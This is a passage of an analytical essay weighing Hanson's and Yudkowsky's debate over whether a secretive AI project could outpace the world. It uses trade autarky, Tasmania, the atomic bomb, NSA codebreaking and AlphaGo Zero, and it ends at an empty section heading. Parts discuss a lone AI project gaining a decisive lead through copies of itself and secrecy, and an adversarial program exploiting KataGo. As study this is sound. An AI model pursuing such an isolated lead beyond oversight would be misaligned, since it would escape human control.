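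Companies' choice of Silicon Valley is only weak evidence that leaks are worth so much, because they may also come for the investors, skilled workers and customers. The area's history also counts against Hanson's prediction about the city in the desert. Palo Alto had seemed too remote for computing when Engelbart was looking for money, but by the 1970s it was home to Xerox PARC. A new place had overtaken older ones, though it took in people and money from elsewhere to do so.

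### Two countries that closed their ports

Japan's rulers closed the country in 1639 because they feared Christian converts and their Portuguese supporters. They banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and admitted only Chinese traders, under tight limits, and Dutch traders, who could send one ship a year to a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour. By the mid-1840s Japan exported about 1.2 cents' worth of goods per person per year. An American naval squadron appeared in 1853, and Japan opened its ports on 4 July 1859 under a treaty it was too weak to refuse. Within seven years it had almost free trade.

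In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) used Japan's opening to trade to estimate how much richer the country would have had to be in 1851–53, its last closed years, to afford what it could have consumed by trading. They took the goods that Japan imported and exported between 1868 and 1875, reduced the quantities to allow for growth since the 1850s, and valued them at the prices of the closed years. The gain from trade is the amount by which the imports, at those prices, were worth more than the exports that paid for them. The imports were worth more because Japan bought goods that had been expensive at home and sold goods that had been cheap.

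The estimated gain from trade was about 0.22 gold ryō per person, when average income was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō. Bernhofen and Brown concluded that trade would have raised Japan's income by at most 8 or 9 percent. The gain could be smaller because their method ignores any rise in costs as workers move into the export trades. About two thirds of it came from woollen cloth, which Japan could not make because it had no sheep, and muskets, which it could not make well because its gunmaking had not advanced in two hundred years.

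Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, studied the United States' sudden closure of its ports in December 1807. Britain and France were at war and both were seizing American ships, so Congress, at President Jefferson's request, forbade American ships to sail to foreign ports. Trade did not stop completely, partly because ships already abroad could still bring goods home. But the price of the main American exports fell by about 27 percent in six months because farmers couldn't sell them abroad, and imported goods eventually became about a third more expensive.

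Irwin also valued the trade of 1807 at embargo prices. The imports were worth $47 million more than the exports and shipping services that had paid for them. He then subtracted customs revenue, net payments from abroad, and an allowance for people switching to other goods and other work. That left a loss of $33 million, or about 5 percent of a year's national product, with a plausible range from 4 percent to nearly 6. The loss was much smaller than the roughly 13 percent of national product that exports and shipping had earned before the embargo.

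Americans could replace some imports. Philadelphia's workshops made more carpets, glass, soap and chemicals, but nobody on the East Coast could start growing coffee or tea. Fourteen months was also too short to build many factories. The House of Representatives had voted 82 to 45 for the embargo, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. In this case Hanson was right that people would not choose autarky for long, even though the loss was only 5 percent.

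The two estimates come from similar methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They are still the best direct evidence on what happens when a whole country stops trading, and they suggest that the losses are fairly small.

### From a nation to a basement

Most countries have never closed their borders, so economists estimate what they would lose with a formula. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that it holds for a whole family of standard trade models. The fraction of real income that a country would lose by closing is

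1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here λ is the share of its spending that goes to domestic goods, and ε is the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch from foreign to domestic goods when foreign goods become more expensive.

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, explain how to estimate the loss from closing a border, using a breakfast cereal, Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, as an example. To value a new cereal, an economist works out the price at which nobody would buy it, then adds up what buyers gain by paying less than that. Closing the border is like raising the price of everything foreign until nobody buys it. A country loses little if it imports little or can easily replace what it imports.

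The table applies the formula to buyers who depend on outsiders to different degrees.

| Share of spending on home-made goods | Loss from closing if ε is 5 | Loss from closing if ε is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 7% |
| 10% | 37% | 21% |
| 1% | 60% | 37% |

The United States belongs near the top row because imports take only about 8 cents of every dollar its people and firms spend. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report estimates of its gains from trade ranging from 2 to 8 percent of national income. A household or a small laboratory belongs near the bottom because it buys almost everything it uses.

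The bottom row applies the formula far beyond the evidence for it, because the formula assumes that ε stays the same all the way down to zero trade. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare warn that demand for imports may be much less elastic when a country is nearly closed. A country that can't buy foreign cars can make do with its own, but it may have no substitute for a medicine that only foreigners know how to make. Ten people who gave up all trade would have no computers if they had to mine their own metal and make their own chips, yet the bottom row implies that they would keep between 40 and 63 percent of their income.

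The formula supports Hanson's claim that a smaller unit loses more by cutting off trade than a larger one. It implies that a basement team would lose much more than 5 percent, but we can't use it to estimate how much more.

### Losing other people's ideas

These estimates all measure what a country loses in goods while its technology stays the same. Bernhofen and Brown chose their years partly because Japan had not yet begun to import much foreign machinery. They rejected J. Richard Huber's earlier estimate that opening up might have raised Japan's income by as much as 65 percent, partly because his period ran into the late 1870s, when Western technology was arriving. That objection is fair for measuring the gains from trading goods, but Hanson's argument is mostly about ideas, which Bernhofen and Brown deliberately left out.

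Japan had fallen far behind the West. Between the 1780s and 1840, new methods cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three quarters and the price of iron by three fifths. The Japanese still spun and wove by hand, much as Westerners had in the mid-eighteenth century, and made iron in small batches, as Europeans had in the fifteenth. They had heard about many of the new methods from the Dutch but had put very few to use. This is a concern for a project that plans to rely on what other people publish, because a description of a machine is of limited use to people who lack the skills and tools to build it.

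The growth rates that Bernhofen and Brown cite give a rough idea of what Japan was missing. Output per person grew by between 0.15 and 0.4 percent a year in the later part of the closed period. Later in the nineteenth century, after Japan had brought in foreign techniques and invested heavily, it grew by 1.5 percent a year. After eight years, a country growing at 1.5 percent a year is 9 percent richer than it would have been at 0.4 percent, which matches the whole one-off gain from trading goods. Foreign ideas can't explain all of the faster growth, since Japan also overthrew its old government in those years. But Bernhofen and Brown thought that the effects of trade on growth were probably much larger than the effect they had measured.

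Even the largest economies get much of their technology from abroad. In *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1994) estimated how much technology flowed between the five leading research economies. These flows can't be observed directly, so they inferred them from data on research, productivity and foreign patents. Patents are a useful clue because inventors have to pay for protection in each country and usually do so only where it seems worthwhile. They estimated that about half of US productivity growth came from foreign technology, although 98 percent of what Americans earned from their inventions came from the US market.

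The second figure suggests that most ideas cross borders without earning their inventors much, which supports the commenter who worried about companies that take without giving back. The first suggests that even a very rich country can depend on others for half its progress. The United States supplied about half of its own, so by the arithmetic used for firms, it would have to double its research output to keep up its old pace if it lost every foreign idea. A country that supplied a tenth of its own progress would need ten times as much research, and a laboratory that supplied a hundredth would need a hundred times as much.

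In their share of the world's research, most countries are closer to the laboratory than to the United States. According to Keller's *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), the seven largest industrial countries produced 64 percent of the world's output in 1995 but accounted for 84 percent of its spending on research and development, leaving 16 percent for all other countries combined.

For a large country, losing foreign ideas could eventually do more harm than losing foreign goods. Suppose, as an invented example, that American productivity would grow by 2 percent a year with foreign ideas and by 1 percent without them. After nine years of isolation, Americans would be more than 8 percent poorer than with foreign ideas, a bigger loss than the highest estimate for giving up foreign goods. After twenty-five years they would be 22 percent poorer. This probably overstates the damage, because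 it assumes that they never replace any of the lost research. A small country or a laboratory would suffer badly in both ways, because it could replace neither the goods nor the ideas.

It also matters whether ideas arrive late or never arrive. In the model in *International Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1999), all countries grow at the same rate in the long run, but those that are slow to adopt new ideas are poorer. A country that learned of everything ten years late would stay a steady distance behind, while one that learned nothing from abroad could fall further behind every year. A basement team that reads the Internet is in the first country's position. A country can still pull ahead while it trades, as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution.

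### Tasmania

Tasmania was isolated for far longer than Japan. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland around 12,000 years ago, according to *Model 9*, part of an online tutorial on models of cultural change. When Europeans first arrived, the Tasmanians had no bone tools, fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers or boomerangs, all of which people on the mainland used. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the islanders had lost valuable skills over about 8,000 years because there were too few of them, not because they were less intelligent than the mainlanders. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes the journalist Michael Balter, who puts the island's eighteenth-century population at about 4,000.

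In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them fall short, because a complicated skill is hard to learn by watching. A few do better than their teacher, by luck or by insight, and the next generation copies the best of these. The more people try, the more likely it is that somebody surpasses the teacher. If α is the typical shortfall, β measures how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

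β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α.

When this value is positive, the skill improves over time, and when it is negative, people gradually lose the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skill is so hard to copy that α is nine times β. A population then needs about 4,550 learners to keep it. With 4,000 the skill slowly declines, and with 40,000 it improves. For an easier skill, with α only five times β, about 83 learners are enough. A small isolated group would therefore lose its complicated skills while keeping its simple ones.

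*Cumulative cultural evolution and demography* objects that Henrich's model, and a later one based on it, make strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners. In Henrich's formula, the best learner's skill rises without limit as the group grows. If learners can't surpass their teacher by much, extra learners add little. Archaeologists also disagree about whether population size explains what they find. People sometimes give up a tool because they no longer need it, and it is hard to tell from one island's history whether that happened or they forgot how to make it.

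Tasmania is therefore a plausible example of how isolation can set a group back, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. If Henrich is right, an isolated group can decline, not just grow slowly, because it has to keep producing exceptional people just to maintain the skills it already has.

### An economy of copies

Unlike a tribe of thirty people or an island of 4,000, an AI could run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed. One copy could study chip design while another studied chemistry and a third wrote software, and they could all share their results. A single project might then have as much division of labour as a country, which would answer much of Hanson's argument.

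The copies would escape the losses between generations in Henrich's model, because software copies exactly and α would be zero. But if every copy also thought and acted in exactly the same way, β would be zero too, and the whole population would learn no more than one of its members. The project would have to make its copies try different things and then give the best result to all of them. People already do something like this with software. Yudkowsky remarked in a 2008 comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that users report bugs to the developers, who fix them for everybody.

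Identical copies would also start with no comparative advantage over one another, so they would have to become different through practice. According to Hanson's essay, specialists get better at improving their specialty, which is a reason to expect this practice to be worthwhile.

Yudkowsky wondered whether specialization would matter so much to machines. He noted that sending information costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer in 2008 did its hard calculations on its own processors rather than on distant specialized ones. Even supercomputers mostly used ordinary processors. He admitted that this proved nothing. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing had each adapted to the conditions of the time, and that nobody knew which way future conditions would push them. Computing has since become somewhat more specialized, with most AI users now sending their requests to distant data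 centres full of specialized chips.

A million copies of the AI might do the work of a million engineers, but they would still need electricity, new chips and laboratory equipment. The project would have to buy these from outsiders unless it also had factories that could reproduce themselves. The copies would all start with the same blind spots, unlike a group of people with different educations. They would also have to rediscover by experiment whatever other companies knew but had never written down.

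Competitors could run copies as well. Isolated projects may become more capable, but so will projects that trade, as Hanson remarked of small groups. Suppose a hundred projects each run a million equally good copies and together do all the world's research. A project that cut itself off would have 1 percent of world innovation. By the arithmetic for isolated firms, it would have to work 99 times faster to keep up with the other ninety-nine, as long as they kept sharing.

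If only one project had such copies, it could cut itself off from everyone else's ideas and still keep pace with the rest of the world once its copies produced half of all new useful knowledge. It would have to reach that point before anyone else could make equally good copies.

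## Secret state projects: the atomic bomb and codebreaking

A team trying to outgrow the rest of the world has to stop others from learning what it knows. At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson said that people in every industry try to keep secrets and fail, and asked why firms don't keep more secrets if all it takes is money. Yudkowsky pointed to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

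In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky remarked that computing never had a "Manhattan moment", when one country crosses a sharp threshold and briefly holds a supreme military advantage, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The bomb and codebreaking are probably the best historical evidence that a closed project can get ahead.

### What the bomb cost

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. That covers the six and a half years from the discovery of fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The government spent almost all of it in the last three years, after putting General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. It had spent only $15 million in the three years before that.

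In 1944, its peak year, the Manhattan Project used 0.4 percent of US output. The bomb cost no more than the US spent on nine days of the war. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, about one American worker in five hundred. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around half a million worked on it in total.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can explode, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Separating it took about 60 percent of the budget. Scientific work took only 8 percent, but even that was probably too much for a small group to do. It came to about $146 million, and Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part.

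Early experts greatly underestimated the size of the job. In July 1941 a British government committee, code-named MAUD, estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times as much. A small team that budgeted from the British estimate would have run out of money long before it had a bomb.

Centrifuges were a much cheaper way to separate uranium. Engineers in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried them but gave up after running into trouble. After the war, small teams in America and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes based on existing engineering, and they were about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. Yudkowsky's basement team hopes for this kind of discovery, an overlooked idea that replaces an enormous effort. The Manhattan Project missed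 this one despite having thousands of scientists, so a large budget does not guarantee finding the best idea first.

### What the project took from outside

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published it almost immediately. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits causes more than one other to split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in Britain, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and told almost nobody. Once fission was public, three other physicists saw that a chain reaction might be possible, all within about a week of one another. Szilard struggled to keep Enrico Fermi, in America, from publishing. He could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to hold back, and it published its results in *Nature* in March and April 1939. By the end of April, *The New York Times* had run an article about the possibility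 of huge fission explosions.

The Americans also owed a great deal to the British. For two years they considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled, until British scientists told them a bomb needed fast ones. Britain also sent them the MAUD report, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then persuaded Washington to take the bomb seriously. Without that visit, the United States might well not have had a bomb by 1945.

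Hitler had forced many Jewish scientists out of Europe, which helped the American programme and damaged the German one. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb probably would not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky, who had all come to America from Europe. Contractors employed almost the entire workforce. Much of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo.

The Manhattan Project tried to keep its work secret, but it took in people, ideas and materials from several countries. The Americans worked out some essential things themselves, including how to arrange uranium in a reactor and how to set off plutonium by implosion, which means using explosives to crush it from all sides at once. But if the project had relied only on American ideas, it would have started later and spent longer on the wrong bomb.

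### A four-year lead

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, a four-year gap that would have been longer without Soviet spies. By one Soviet estimate, they sent home 10,000 typed pages, including very detailed plans of the implosion bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had come with the British to Los Alamos, the American project's main laboratory. The table, drawn from Ord's account, separates what the spies supplied from what Soviet scientists found themselves, and compares both with what happened in Germany.

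| What a bomb project had to learn | United States | Soviet Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons | Learned it from Britain | Worked it out | Probably never considered it |
| Graphite works well in a reactor | Worked it out and kept it secret | Worked it out and published it | Measured it wrongly and never noticed |
| Lumps of uranium in a lattice make an efficient reactor | Worked it out in 1939 | Worked it out soon after spies reported in 1943 that unenriched uranium would do | First tried it in February 1945 |
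| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Worked it out in 1940 | Learned it from spies in 1943 | Worked it out in 1940 |
| Implosion can set off plutonium | Worked it out | Learned it from spies in 1945 | Never got that far |

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. Richard Rhodes, whose histories Ord relies on, estimates two years, mainly because Soviet scientists heard about plutonium in March 1943. Otherwise they would have had to wait for the Smyth Report, an official account of much of the project that the Americans released in August 1945. On these estimates, the American lead would have been five or six years without spying.

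The spies helped most by correcting mistakes. Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor must mix its uranium evenly with graphite or heavy water, which would have required enriched uranium. As soon as they heard that ordinary uranium was enough, they found the right arrangement themselves. German physicists had nobody to tell them they were wrong about graphite, although the Soviet result had been available in an American journal, the *Physical Review*, since 1940. A secretive project that plans to rely on other people's publications still has to notice which ones matter.

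Attempts at secrecy also revealed information. In 1940, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor, and the Americans removed that sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized the problem must be important.

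Most of the four years, though, probably came from a shortage of uranium and the time needed to build reactors and factories, rather than from secrecy. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 other staff, and it was desperately short of uranium. Its leader, Igor Kurchatov, said that uranium captured in Germany brought its first reactor forward by about a year. The Soviet government expanded the programme immediately after Hiroshima and had a bomb four years later. The Americans had needed three years after committing fully. Even a government with complete American plans would have had to spend much of that time on construction.

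By using the bomb, the United States also gave away its most valuable secret, which was that one could be built. Before August 1945, no government could be sure that any amount it could afford to spend would produce a bomb. Ord compares this to an auction in which everybody pays their bid and the losers get nothing. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government knew that its spending would produce a weapon.

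The American lead did not grow afterwards. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, so the American lead in hydrogen bombs was between one and three years. An atomic bomb does not help anybody design a better bomb. Hanson thought a sharp threshold and cheap hardware would favour a first mover. The atomic bomb had the sharp threshold, because a bomb that fizzles is useless, but not the cheap hardware. When the war ended, the Americans were producing enough uranium-235 for one bomb every two months.

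Based on the spying at Los Alamos, Ord guesses that an AI team with equally good security would still lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. That would be too soon for the team to leave safety work until the end. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had unusual help from foreigners who sympathized with communism. Codebreakers have kept some of their secrets for much longer than two years.

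### Two secrets the codebreakers kept

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Each person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the system known as RSA.

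Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had discovered public-key cryptography first. A reader's comment under Pickens's *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, dates James Ellis's basic idea to the end of 1969 and Clifford Cocks's practical method to 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but its lead lasted only about six years for the idea and four for a working method, because even perfect secrecy doesn't stop other people from making the same discovery.

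However, a reputation for being ahead can discourage rivals. In *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010), Hellman recalls that all his colleagues told him cryptography was a waste of time. They said the NSA had spent decades and a huge budget on it, so he would find nothing new, and if he did, the agency would classify it. They were partly right, since GCHQ already had the idea, but Hellman's work still mattered because he published it.

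The longer lead was in codebreaking. In the mid-1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which scrambles a message in sixteen rounds and became the US national standard in 1977. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described a new attack on such ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and patterns in how the encrypted versions differ gradually reveal the key. The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds in fewer than 2⁵⁶ steps, the number of possible keys.

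The sixteen-round Data Encryption Standard held up suspiciously well against differential cryptanalysis. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, a 1994 paper by Don Coppersmith of IBM, said that the designers had built in safeguards against the technique from the beginning. To break the full cipher this way, an attacker would have to get more than 10¹⁵ bytes (a million gigabytes) of chosen text encrypted. IBM's researchers had found the technique in 1974, sixteen years before it became public, and the NSA had asked them to keep it secret. One reason, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, was that disclosure would weaken America's competitive advantage over other countries in cryptography. Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack since then, but Coppersmith did not answer.

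The designers kept this secret for thirteen years. Anybody could study DES in that time, but no outsider published the reason for its odd design. The designers had strengthened the cipher against an attack unknown to outsiders, who suspected instead that its unexplained parts hid a weakness. Far fewer people had to keep quiet than with the bomb. Half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, and a handful of them were spies. A small team can keep a secret more easily than a large one, which counts in favour of Yudkowsky's basement.

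However, sixteen years overstates how far the NSA was ahead of the best people outside it. IBM, a private company, had found the technique while designing a product. The NSA was well ahead of the universities partly because IBM agreed to keep it secret.

### How the NSA's lead shrank

Brian Snow, a retired technical director at the NSA, discussed the agency's lead in cryptography with Diffie, Hellman, Rivest and Shamir at a conference in March 2010. "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study," he told them, calling this cheating. The agency also had a good budget and a department of PhDs who worked only on cryptography. Waters reports that Snow thought it was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average". According to the summary Pickens posted, Snow said the gap had been huge in the 1980s but the agency had been losing ground for twenty years.

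The NSA spent decades doing what Snow called "cheating", reading outsiders' research without publishing its own, and Yudkowsky planned the same for his basement. The NSA's lead probably shrank anyway because its advantage, like a similarly secretive firm's, depended on its share of the field's research. When few outsiders worked on cryptography, the NSA could do a large part of the research, but its share fell as universities and companies joined in.

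The evidence for this is thin. Snow was speaking from memory about a former employer, and nobody could check his account. Two years earlier, in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Blaze, 2008), the cryptographer Matt Blaze had pointed out that outsiders had little to go on. He wondered whether the agency was merely a strong centre of expertise or a mathematical superpower that could break every public cipher.

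Shamir thought the NSA might have been behind academics in some areas. He had searched the titles of declassified papers from its technical journals and found none on public-key cryptography. Snow replied that people who invent the same thing separately don't always use the same words for it. That is possible, and titles are weak evidence. If Shamir was right, though, the agency was years ahead of academics in attacking one kind of cipher but behind them in public-key cryptography.

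The NSA also overlooked things it was not looking for. Aaronson's *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* discusses a declassified document about academic research. He accepts that the more theoretical work was of no immediate interest to the agency, but three of the academics behind it later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

In 2013, two years after Yudkowsky praised the NSA's secrecy, Edward Snowden leaked a large number of its documents. One was an intelligence budget in which the director of national intelligence mentioned "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Schneier was sceptical, writing in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (Wired, 2013) that the mathematics would still be the most secure part of any encryption system and that he worried far more about bad software and bad passwords. But in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*,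 he thought it reasonable to assume that the agency knew techniques for attacking elliptic curves, a newer form of public-key cryptography, that academics did not. If so, users could protect themselves with longer keys, unless the secret techniques broke the system completely.

### Ahead in one thing

Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that history was full of teams that got far ahead of others. Hanson replied that they did so only "on a relatively narrow thing", but an AI in a basement would have to get ahead on everything. Yudkowsky said he was imagining a lead in one narrow technology, intelligence, which he thought of as a machine with a particular design and function, like a car. Hanson thought "intelligence" was closer to "betterness", a name for a vast range of useful abilities.

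The bomb and the codebreakers' discoveries fit Hanson's description. The Manhattan Project did not put the United States ahead in farming or medicine, and knowing how to attack a cipher did not help the NSA build a faster computer. A large lead in one technology therefore need not spread to others. But neither a bomb nor a method of attacking ciphers can do research, so we can't infer from these examples what would happen with a technology that can.

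The bomb and the secret work on codes are also poor evidence for what a small team could do. Governments paid for the bomb and for most of the work on codes, and IBM was already a huge company. Yudkowsky did not expect a government to build the first powerful AI. He told a questioner that nothing happens when governments try to develop AI. He thought the right few researchers, free to follow their ideas, would matter more than large numbers of people or computers, which may be true of AI but was not true of the bomb.

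Successful projects are also easier to remember than failures. In 2008 Hanson wrote of "a vast graveyard of wasteful government projects" that officials had justified as races their country had to win. He thought governments are bad at guessing which races they can win and overestimate the rewards of coming first. Five major powers, for example, tried to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only the United States, with Britain's help, had succeeded by the end of the war.

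Asked whether government secrecy could concentrate power in the way Yudkowsky described, Hanson agreed that secrecy could make sense in a total war. A country with a technology that has strong military uses and few others would be wise to keep it within its alliance. Otherwise, he argued, a country usually gains more by sharing the technology so that everybody can help improve it. He said that "you can often just screw it up by trying to keep it secret" and that people are too quick to think as if they were at war.

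Yudkowsky replied that the same logic would rule out wars, since both sides could always do better by agreeing on the outcome without fighting. This answers only part of Hanson's argument, because Hanson also considered what gives an individual country an advantage. But governments can misjudge their own interests as well as the common interest.

The bomb easily passes Hanson's test, but public-key cryptography fails it because its greatest uses turned out to be civilian, such as protecting a large part of the world's online shopping and banking. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret through years of peace, while American researchers published the idea and got the credit. Hanson seems to have been right that this kind of secrecy loses more than it gains, but GCHQ still chose it.

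## Go and mathematics: fields where one project got ahead

The secret state projects don't show whether a lead in AI would spread from one field to others. That depends largely on whether content or architecture makes a mind powerful. Hanson favoured content, while Yudkowsky favoured architecture and thought a well-designed AI could work out for itself whatever it couldn't download.

*Debating Yudkowsky* reports Yudkowsky's point that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that some general feature of their brains helps with everything. People also make many characteristic mistakes in reasoning, so a better design may be possible. Hanson answered that the correlation might come from brain chemistry, or from able people marrying one another, and that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost.

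Hanson also drew on the history of AI. Yudkowsky respected the architecture of Eurisko more than that of any other program, but its author, Doug Lenat, had concluded from it that the main obstacle was content. Lenat thought that the more a program knows, the faster it can learn. He went on to build Cyc, a program with a huge store of facts, though Hanson admitted that it still didn't learn fast. Hanson also observed that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

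### Learning Go from nothing

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and people have studied how to play it well for more than two thousand years. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played its first games at random.

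AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself (*self-play*). Its neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero uses these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. After the game, the training program adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search results and its predictions of the winner come closer to the actual outcome. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better moves to train the network on.

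After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Master used much the same method, but its training had started from human games.

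Silver and colleagues trained a similar network to imitate expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The researchers also compared network designs on the same data. A newer kind of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points higher wins about 97 percent of games. In Go, then, a few general improvements in architecture made programs much stronger, and a program with enough time to practise did better without human examples.

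In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to believe that large stores of human knowledge should prevent an AI from overtaking people quickly, but AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better. Yudkowsky also thought the program was much too simple to fit Hanson's picture of AI companies that depend on specialized parts from many suppliers.

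Hanson (2017) replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. These tools had not come close to adding up to a human-level mind. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed.

Hanson was right that success at one board game is weak evidence of general ability. Go is unusual in that its rules determine who won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game without human judgment. No such rules determine whether a business plan is sound or a medicine works. Yudkowsky was right that the system needed no human Go knowledge, but its makers relied heavily on other people's computer science. Researchers at Microsoft had invented the newer kind of network it used,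 and earlier Go programmers had developed its search method.

### How soon others caught up

DeepMind published its method but did not release the program. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, soon started Leela Zero, an open project to repeat the work. He estimated that the training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to contribute computing time.

Facebook moved faster, releasing a program called ELF OpenGo in May 2018, seven months after DeepMind's paper. The program had won all fourteen of its games against four leading Korean professionals. Anyone could download it, and Leela Zero's volunteers began using its games in their own training. Facebook later trained a version from scratch on 2,000 graphics processors.

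The computing power needed then fell sharply. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, which overtook Facebook's final program after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu worked at Jane Street, which had hosted the 2011 debate. Some of the savings came from general improvements, and some from features specific to Go, such as teaching the network to predict who would own each part of the board. A little human-supplied content like this still helped a developer who couldn't afford DeepMind's computers.

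DeepMind's lead over programs that the public could use was therefore between seven and sixteen months, depending on which successor counts as an equal. The exact length is unknown because DeepMind never entered AlphaGo Zero in a match against those programs. The lead would probably have lasted longer if DeepMind had kept its method secret. But AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go did not help DeepMind stay ahead, since a Go program can't design a better Go program.

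Self-play also left weaknesses that outsiders found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although it was poor at ordinary Go. One of its tricks was to let KataGo surround a group of stones and then capture the surrounding ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. KataGo's millions of games against itself had not fixed this weakness, because an opponent with the same weakness will never exploit it. A closed project that relies on copies of one AI to criticize each other's work would face the same difficulty.

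### Programs that start from human text

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start by learning to predict a huge amount of human writing. Developers then train them further, partly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Hanson was right that an AI would need to inherit a vast amount of content and that hardware would be important. But he had taken seriously Cyc's approach of having people enter facts one at a time, which language models didn't need. They learned the content from text using a fairly simple general method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's AI that reads the Internet. Several companies have trained models on much the same text, so doing this gives none of them an advantage over the others.

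The remaining question is whether a model that has learned from human knowledge can produce new knowledge, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Mathematics is the best place to look for an answer, because a computer can check a proof much as it can use the rules of Go to tell who won.

### From small improvements to a Millennium problem

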